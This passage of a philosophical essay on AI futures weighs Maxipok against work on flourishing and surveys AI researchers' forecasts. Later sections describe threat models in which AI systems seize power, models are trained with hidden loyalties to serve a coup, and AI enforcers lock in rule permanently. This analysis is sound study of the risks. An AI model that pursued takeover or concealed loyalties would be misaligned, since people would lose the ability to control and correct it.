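Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people care about. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and few would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. His argument doesn't cover concern for people who aren't born yet.

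The models also treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than the death of nearly everyone will reject this. Jones makes the same simplification and concedes that people who see a difference between the two may want to accept less risk.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case while keeping the option to deny endorsing it. The accusation seems too harsh, since the paper's subtitle limits it to "existing people", and Bostrom has said that he doesn't accept this perspective as the whole truth about ethics. But Häggström has a point about how decision-makers could use the paper. Its abstract says that high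 probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and a hurried reader may miss the conditions.

Another objection is that medical research could extend our lives without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of AI systems built for narrower tasks. If such research raised our remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the threshold for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97% to 93% without discounting, but from 44% to 23% at a 3% discount rate.

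Longer lives would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that is sure to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. We could then delay superintelligence by fifty years with no greater risk of death than a ten-year delay carries now. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, and notes that waiting would leave us exposed to engineered viruses and other dangers. He doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is, although the case for waiting depends heavily on it.

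## Whether the value of the future is all or nothing

In Bostrom's simplest model of superintelligence, either everyone dies or everyone lives much longer. Many longtermists similarly expect the whole future to be either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. If they are right, we can improve the future only by making disaster less likely. But if humanity could also survive and achieve only a tenth or a half of what it might have, then raising that fraction matters too.

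### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

Bostrom's Maxipok is a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An occasional bad result would not refute a rule of thumb, but Maxipok would be a poor one if its followers regularly overlooked better ways to help.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that reducing existential risk can make the future worse in expectation. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would be authoritarian and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If survival without this government is worth 1, the expected value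 of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who follows Maxipok, the rule that we should minimise existential risk, has to choose the government anyway.

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript *x* stands for the action, and *b* for a baseline in which we waste the resources. The action then gains:

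(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, and the part after it is its *trajectory impact*. The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so it makes the future worse by 0.04.

Maxipok is a good guide if trajectory impact is always negligible, and Dichotomy would make it negligible. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Likely futures form one cluster at or near zero and another at some high value, with little in between, and nothing we do can produce a future outside the two clusters. To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, they add two assumptions that they don't dispute. The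 first is that we can change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and the second is that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

Bostrom himself was more cautious, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if many futures in between are about equally plausible.

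### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers. *Surviving* is the chance that we avoid a future worth roughly nothing. *Flourishing* is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve.

His own estimates are close to 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which gives the future an expected value of 8%. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, as would raising Flourishing to just 12.5%. The table compares the gains from solving each problem completely. Its first row comes from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell.

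| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if Flourishing were 100% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

A hypothetical example with three outcomes shows why Dichotomy matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a future worth 0, a 70% chance of one worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one worth 1. The expected value is 0.17. If we rule out the worst outcome and divide its probability between the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, the expected value rises to 0.2125. If we instead move ten percentage points from the middle outcome to the best one, it rises to 0.26. The second change adds about four times as much expected value per percentage point moved.

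Without the middle outcome, the future has a 20% chance of being worth 0 and an 80% chance of being worth 1. Survival then guarantees the best future, so only a better chance of survival can raise the expected value.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving may not have a very good future. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or in a badly run one, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing is 10% on average. But if we learn that our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, so we should expect Flourishing of only 1.9%. Saving the world would then be worth about a fifth as much as it seemed.

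On the other hand, if the best algorithms can get far more out of a computer than today's can, an AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also contain more value. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing, though they call the matter debatable.

### How hard a near-best future is to reach

A figure of 10% for Flourishing may seem absurdly low to anyone who thinks a rich, free and peaceful world would be close to ideal. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes such a world and calls it "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

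Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how good common-sense utopia is. It is less than half as good as the best feasible future if a 50–50 gamble between that future and extinction would be better than common-sense utopia for certain. Few people would want to take that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their position isn't intuitively obvious. They call a future *near-best* if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and *mostly great* if it achieves at least 50%. They claim that only a narrow range of futures is even mostly great.

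Like Yudkowsky, they argue that a single mistake could destroy most of the future's value, and they add that the people who made it might never notice. Future people might own conscious digital minds as people now own software. Or they might fill the galaxy with machines that feel constant bliss, which would be a triumph if pleasure is all that matters but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter too. Many past societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women without seeing anything wrong, and today tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year.

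Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. Suppose there are five factors and we score each from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.59. One that scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the other is worth only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. If the scores are independent and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth 0.03. Only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48, and only about 1.5% are worth at least half of that, or 0.24.

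The assumption that the five scores are independent may be wrong, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also get other questions right. If the scores were always equal, about 14% of futures would be worth more than 0.48.

A narrow target doesn't by itself support Dichotomy. With five independent factors, most futures are worth close to zero, but there is no second cluster at the top. About 8% of futures are worth more than 0.1, and almost none are worth more than 0.9. Two clusters would appear only if some societies aimed at the best future and reached it while the rest fell far short.

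### Whether value has an upper limit

The width of the target also depends on how value adds up across a large universe. The table summarises what different views require for a mostly great future.

| View of value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value has no limit and grows in proportion to the resources people use well | Most of the 20 billion galaxies we could affect, put to almost exactly the best use |
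| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same, if the universe contains many other civilisations |
| The value humanity can add has a low upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| The value humanity can add has a low upper limit, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first | More good than bad, by a modest margin |

If there are many other civilisations, then on the view in the second row, humanity could change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so value would still grow roughly in proportion to our resources.

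Only the view in the last row makes a mostly great future easy to reach. It has the strange consequence that a future would be mostly great even if it consisted of a million galaxies of happiness, a million galaxies of misery that exactly cancelled out the happiness, and one common-sense utopia around a single star.

Some defenders of Dichotomy might still appeal to a low upper limit on value. If common-sense utopia is close to the limit, nearly every decent civilisation that survives will be close to it too. MacAskill and Assadi accept that this view has intuitive support, since it would seem mad to swap common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But for this defence to work, the limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it and high enough that we haven't already reached it.

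They also doubt that there is a matching limit on how bad things can get. Without one, bad futures range from slightly bad to almost unimaginably bad instead of clustering near zero, so making them less terrible could be very valuable. Humanity could reach roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If common-sense utopia around one star is nearly as good as things can get, then even a tiny chance that people fill all of those systems with misery would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and nobody who accepts that should follow Maxipok.

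Someone who isn't sure whether value has a limit can average over the possibilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view without a limit and 0.8 on each of the two views with an upper limit, so its average value is about 0.53, which is close to neither worthless nor the best. But this assumes the best feasible future is equally valuable on all three views, and they think the fairest ways of comparing such views would give more weight to the one without a limit.

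### Whether the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest

Even if value had no upper limit, possible futures could fall into two clusters by value if one way of using matter and energy produced vastly more value than any other likely way. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". A civilisation that made as much valorium as possible would have an excellent future, and any other civilisation's future would be nearly worthless by comparison. More precisely, they suppose that other uses that do some good have, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

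Whether the value of the future is all or nothing depends on how people are likely to use resources. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this is not evidence for the all-or-nothing view. Most arrangements of matter aren't cars either, and General Motors still makes cars because it arranges matter deliberately.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

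MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than anything we know, the three days would be the better choice. Most people would probably prefer the ten years, though they may be unable to imagine what they would miss. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim.

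### Whether people would aim for the best future

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments because he doesn't want them to change his mind. A freer society could also go wrong if most people followed their own interests or a mistaken ideology.

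Superintelligent advisers would make reflection easier. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, accepts that they could correct the factual errors and faulty reasoning that cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people may not ask for advice that challenges their values. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who broadly share their outlook.

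Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right view and act on it, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may be so alien that people who learn them feel no wish to follow them. If they don't, and what is good depends on what each person would want after reflection, little would draw different people to the same answer. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which kinds of experience are best, and each might see the other's ideal galaxy as mostly wasted.

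Great wealth might favour altruism, even among people who care about it only a little, because people soon run out of things to buy for themselves but can always find more good to do. So far the effect looks weak. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own more galaxies than a rival.

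### What trade between moral views could achieve

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only some people aim for the best outcome and trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, while a minority wants to maximise total welfare. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. For example, a group that values pleasure and a group that values wisdom could create people who are both happy and wise.

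In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) makes a related case on behalf of people who want to reduce suffering. He argues that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for control of everything.

Trade achieves much less when several groups each want as many galaxies as possible for a different and very specific purpose, because no group can then give up something it hardly values. Trade also brings the danger of threats. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Good outcomes also become less likely if only a few people hold power, because the right moral view may then have nobody to bargain for it. Majority rule could also make good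 outcomes less likely by letting most people ban what a minority values most.

MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these persuaded him to raise the figure to around 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. These numbers are judgements, and the comparison with survival depends heavily on them. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, solving the problem of Flourishing is worth 36 times as much as solving the problem of Surviving. If Flourishing is 50% instead, it is worth 4 times as much.

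### Divided resources and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi raise two objections to every argument for Dichotomy. The first is that control of resources may be divided. If half of the galaxies belong to people who use them in the best possible way and half to people who do nothing valuable with them, the future is worth about half of what it could be. Any other split gives a different value, so there is no reason to expect the possible values of the future to fall into only two clusters. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would be a lasting improvement, even though it would not prevent any existential catastrophe.

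This is less convincing if thousands of groups share the galaxies. Their successes and failures might average out, in which case all futures where we survive would have similar value, and our main task would be to survive until the galaxies are divided. But the average would still depend on how common good values were at that point.

The other objection is that we should be deeply uncertain about all of these questions. Someone who thinks Dichotomy might be false should give some weight to futures in between. However, her uncertainty also makes survival more important than MacAskill's figures suggest. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to the view that every surviving future is near-best and a 50% chance to the view that Flourishing is 10%. Her overall figure for Flourishing is then 55%. With an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the future is worth about 3 times as much as making survival certain.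 So someone unsure about Dichotomy still has reason to work on both.

### How lock-in could happen without a catastrophe

Maxipok could still be right if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would justify a different rule, maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would remove the usual longtermist reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A civilisation of human origin would continue even if AI systems killed everyone and took over.

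MacAskill and Assadi also think other effects could be permanent. They call civilisation's entry into a persistent state *lock-in*, and they think it is at least as likely this century as extinction. It could happen in two main ways.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can. Rulers could instruct AGI systems to enforce a constitution forever. The systems could keep backups in many places and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals hadn't changed.

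The other is the settlement of space. The distances between stars would help protect each settlement, and its defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. If defence is much easier than attack, the first group to claim each region could hold it indefinitely and preserve its own values and form of government there.

Much smaller events could decide who is in charge when this happens. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty. If developers build AGI while he is in power, he could use it to make his rule permanent. The legal status of the first digital minds, the rules for claiming other planets, and whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic could have equally lasting effects.

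Tarsney expected that later generations would undo most reforms or would have introduced them anyway. An AI enforcer would make reforms harder to undo, but our efforts would still achieve little if someone else would soon have locked in the same reforms. An enforcer that keeps learning about the world might also come to interpret its constitution in ways its founders never intended.

### What defenders of Maxipok can reply

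Defenders of Maxipok can replace the strict version of Dichotomy with the weaker claim that most lasting mistakes would reduce the future's value by more than 90%. Preventing those mistakes would then count as reducing existential risk, and cases like the world government, which reduces that value by 5%, would be rare. The weaker claim would be enough to support Maxipok as a rule of thumb, although it wouldn't cover a future in which good and bad groups share the galaxies.

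The weaker claim also shows how much depends on what counts as a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On the view that value has no upper limit, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, or 0.01%, so it would count as an existential catastrophe even with a hundred billion people living wonderful lives. Someone who accepts this can follow Maxipok and still work on many of the problems MacAskill lists under Flourishing.

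Others may expect that solving alignment would bring a near-best future anyway, because an aligned superintelligence could work out what is best and do it. But its owners would have to want it to do so. Developers could instead give it good values of its own and a willingness to reflect on them. MacAskill counts this as work on Flourishing because it goes beyond making AI systems accept correction.

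The most serious practical objection is that we may not know how to improve Flourishing. MacAskill himself considers this the best argument against his position, and it is why he claims only that Flourishing is roughly as high a priority as Surviving. There are several reasons for pessimism:

- People want to stay alive, so warnings about extinction can win support, while few people care how anyone uses distant galaxies. Some would oppose rights for AI systems out of self-interest.
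- A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. Rules for space or for digital minds usually require governments to agree.
- Some of these problems will arise only after AI has become far more capable. Early work on them may turn out to be irrelevant, and later AI systems may do it better.
- New fields take years to produce results, and superintelligence may arrive first.

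Governments also find it easier to agree that nobody should end the world than to agree on what kind of world should follow.

MacAskill and Trammell reply that so few people work on these problems that the first efforts could achieve a lot. They guess that Flourishing receives a tenth to a hundredth as much money and work as Surviving. On MacAskill's figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, a project that removes 1% of the risk to survival does as much good as one that closes 0.03% of the gap between the future we expect and the best one. Work on Flourishing could therefore make much less progress and still do as much good, but nobody has shown that any particular project can close even 0.03% of the gap.

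### What viatopia recommends

If we don't know what the best future looks like, we can't aim for it directly. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes the more modest goal of reaching viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The word is MacAskill's and means "by way of this place". He compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do.

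MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but many past utopias look horrible to us now. Others prefer to solve urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, because people will need some way to decide which come first.

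Some things are useful to almost any society, whatever its aims. MacAskill suggests wealth, scientific knowledge, very low levels of catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as time to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and a wide range of futures that remain possible. The "long reflection", which he and Ord have promoted, is a version of viatopia in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes time to work out what kind of society would be best.

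In practice, this means delaying permanent decisions and improving the ones we can't delay. MacAskill and Assadi suggest several policies:

- International agreements could slow the development of AGI and give people more time to think.
- Treaties on digital minds and space could expire unless governments renew them.
- A temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming resources beyond the Earth too early.
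- Governments could share control over AGI, so that no single country or company dominates.

They think longtermists should work on any "grand challenge", an event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Preventing extinction easily qualifies, and viatopia also includes low catastrophic risk, so supporters of Maxipok could back much of this programme.

The programme is less clear about what to do when its aims conflict. Faster AI development could bring wealth and cures sooner, while slower development would leave more time for reflection. MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but institutions that are hard to overturn are themselves partly locked in. In the bioweapons example, governments might seek a world authority with a fixed term, which could protect people without permanently deciding how they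 live. They would then need a way to make sure it gave up power when the term ended.

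## The range of futures with advanced AI

The forecast that superintelligence will bring either a near-best future or human extinction leaves out at least six kinds of future that philosophers and AI researchers have described. For example, a world authority that refused to give up power when its term ended would leave people alive in a future far short of the best.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

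*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have much less reason to look after people.

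A government funded by income tax benefits from keeping its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue comes from a few companies that run on AI, the citizens' health hardly affects the budget, and a general strike no longer stops the economy. Citizens could still vote, but they might get their news from AI systems and choose between politicians who all follow AI advice. Each loss of influence would make further losses harder to resist.

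This result could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that bans automation may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think current trends and incentives could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe in this way, even without a single transformative advance in AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is open to question because people would notice losing their jobs long before they lost all political influence, and they could elect a government that slowed automation. Slowing down might put their country at a disadvantage against competitors, but rivals facing the same unrest could agree to slow down together.

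### How a small group could seize power

Today even a dictator depends on other people, since soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can ignore orders. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A president whose army consists of such systems doesn't have to worry about mutiny.
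- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve him and then sell it to the armed forces.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, for instance if a company used a new model for months before anyone outside knew about it.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup would be deliberate and could be over quickly. The new rulers could then use AI systems to enforce their rule indefinitely.

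Many researchers share the worry. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Their most common concerns were the concentration of power and fast AI progress in secret, which would make exclusive access easier.

Democracies can also become authoritarian without a coup. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's ten largest economies will join China and Russia as authoritarian states by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same. But many authoritarian governments have fallen, so we can't tell from a forecast for 2040 whether such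 a government would last for centuries.

### Life after an AI takeover

If AI systems took power for themselves, they might still let people live. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest of the Solar System would give up very little by leaving us alone. Even a slight concern for people would be enough reason to do so.

Yudkowsky has replied that a favour can take few resources and still not happen. A billionaire could give you $100 without noticing, but he probably won't. The disagreement is about whether training would leave a system with any concern for people.

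In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one. On these figures, most people would survive in about half of the scenarios where AI takes over. Their lives might be comfortable or miserable, because a system that cares slightly about people might not care about their freedom.

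### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures could contain so much suffering that it would have been better for humanity to die out. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, distinguishes several ways this could happen. Suffering can be a side effect of pursuing something else efficiently, as it is in factory farming. A civilisation might similarly run experiments on conscious programs without caring what they feel. Suffering can also be deliberate, if someone is cruel or carries out a threat. And it can occur naturally, as it does among wild animals, which people might take with them to other planets.

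Even a low rate of suffering could affect a huge number of beings. If a civilisation ran a trillion digital minds and 1% of them lived in agony, ten billion beings would suffer, more than the number of people alive today. Whether such a future would be worse than extinction depends on how we weigh extreme suffering.

### Prosperity with a great moral error

A rich and peaceful society could also make a terrible mistake without noticing. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, people own digital minds and treat them much worse than they could. If such minds die when someone stops running them, enormous numbers of them could die. Owning a being with moral status might also be wrong even if the being enjoyed its work.

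Society could make the opposite mistake by giving digital minds full voting rights. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and one million digital ones, and the number of digital voters doubles every year. After six years, 64 million digital voters can outvote the humans. If human values are especially important, handing over control this way might lose almost everything worthwhile.

People who profit from digital labour would have a motive to believe that digital minds feel nothing, and they might train their AI advisers to agree. Others might know that digital minds have feelings and not care. It may also be impossible to avoid every error that somebody would consider terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with many different moral views already see a catastrophe in the present world, but they each see a different one. Opponents of abortion point to the over 70 million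 abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

### Slow change without superintelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the utopian and the dystopian picture of AI because both treat it as a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They use this thesis to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

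They expect slow change because an invention goes through several stages before it transforms an economy. Narayanan uses the example of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers first have to turn a model into a product, such as an editor that helps people write code. Early users then build simple apps with it, and people and organisations adapt their habits only later. A model that does well in tests may not make a useful product. Factories likewise took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.

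In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gave the example of radiologists, who are still in demand although AI can help read scans. He rejected both the idea that superintelligence is imminent and the idea that AI is a passing fad.

The pair restated their position in September 2025 in a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, since a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, a single impressive model doesn't refute them, but a long run of rapid progress would count against their prediction about capabilities.

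Researchers still disagree about how far off superintelligence is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 5.9% said superintelligence already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

Slow adoption is better evidence about AI's benefits than about its dangers. Regulators, hospitals and patients all have to accept a new cancer treatment, but a coup using AI requires only a few people to adopt the technology.

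### Whether the list refutes the binary view

The table compares the six futures. Its entries are rough, because each row covers many possible worlds.

| Future | Who survives | Who holds power | How well lives go | Whether people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Most people at first, perhaps nobody later | Institutions that run mainly on AI | Perhaps comfortable at first, worse as neglect grows | Early on, but less and less |
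| Power in the hands of a small group | Most people | A ruler or a few allies | Depends on the rulers | Very hard if AI systems enforce their rule |
| AI takeover that spares people | Some or all people | AI systems | Anything from comfort to misery | Only if the systems allow it |
| Vast suffering | Many beings, not necessarily human | Cruel or indifferent rulers, human or AI | Terribly for a huge number | Depends on who is in charge |
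| Prosperity with a great moral error | Nearly everyone | People, perhaps in a democracy | Very well for most people, perhaps badly for digital minds | Yes, if enough people notice and care |
| Slow change without superintelligence | Nearly everyone | People and their existing institutions | Probably better over time, but unevenly | Mostly yes |

Listing possible futures doesn't by itself refute a forecast. Someone who expects utopia or extinction can accept that all six futures are possible and still think them unlikely.

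A defender of the utopia-or-extinction view can say that some other futures are only stages on the way to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to afford what they need to survive. A coup could also end in extinction. The plotters would have to give AI systems enough force to defeat an army, and if those systems had goals of their own, they could keep that power.

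The length of such a stage is uncertain. If a powerless humanity had a 10% chance of dying out in each century, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving for a thousand years. But a system with the goal of keeping people alive might protect them for as long as the system lasted.

Another reply is that some of these futures, such as an endless tyranny or a takeover that leaves people permanently powerless, already count as existential catastrophes. But this changes the forecast from "utopia or extinction" to the weaker claim "utopia or existential catastrophe". Christiano put the chance that we irreversibly ruin our future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, but the chance that most people die in that time at 20%, so most people would still be alive after ten years in more than half of his ruined futures.

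She can also set aside the possibility of slow change, since the binary view is about what happens if superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, so they could be right about the next few decades without refuting her. Their view does count against anyone who predicts utopia or extinction without making the prediction conditional on superintelligence.

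The hardest cases for the binary view are a human dictatorship and a prosperous society that makes a grave moral error. Either could arise with superintelligence and last without leading to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude them by arguing that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent system, so no human ruler or society will be left in charge. Optimists can argue that a well-meaning superintelligence would prevent tyranny and correct our moral mistakes. Anyone who thinks that people might control such a system and use it badly has reason to expect an outcome between utopia and extinction.

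### How AI researchers spread their probabilities

The longest-running evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research organisation that has surveyed them since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results. When researchers were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

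The median had doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10%, while the mean had risen less sharply from 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

The question can't test the binary view because it combines extinction and permanent disempowerment into one outcome. A researcher who sees an 18% chance that AI systems will kill everyone could give the same answer as one who sees an 18% chance that they will keep everyone comfortable but permanently powerless.

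The 2023 survey is more useful here because it also covered good and middling outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

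Most respondents spread their probability across the whole range of outcomes, and 64% gave some to both extremes. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, down from a mean of 14% in 2022. The average combined probability of the two extremes also fell slightly.

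Most researchers didn't leave the middle categories empty, as someone sure of utopia or extinction would have. But their answers don't show that they reject Dichotomy, the philosophers' assumption that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Respondents judged how good or bad AI would be for humanity, without being asked to compare the result with the best feasible future. A researcher who expects cures and wealth for everyone might choose "extremely good", while Moorhouse and MacAskill could consider the same future only a small fraction as good as what we might have achieved.

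The Cybernews poll had similar results. Of its 103 respondents, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Respondents seem to have chosen a single answer, so the poll doesn't show how sure they were.

When AI Impacts asked researchers which scenarios deserve concern over the next thirty years, several futures that people would survive ranked above losing control of AI. In the latest survey, around 70% were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and a similar share about growing inequality, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. However, researchers may be more concerned about a scenario because they think it more likely or because they think it would be worse, and the answers don't separate the two.

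*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about harm by 2030 in a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. They estimated a more than 10% chance that the centralisation of power would have catastrophic results, even with practical countermeasures. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they assigned probability to moderate as well as catastrophic harm. Their threshold for a catastrophe was a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far below extinction.

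### How far to trust the surveys

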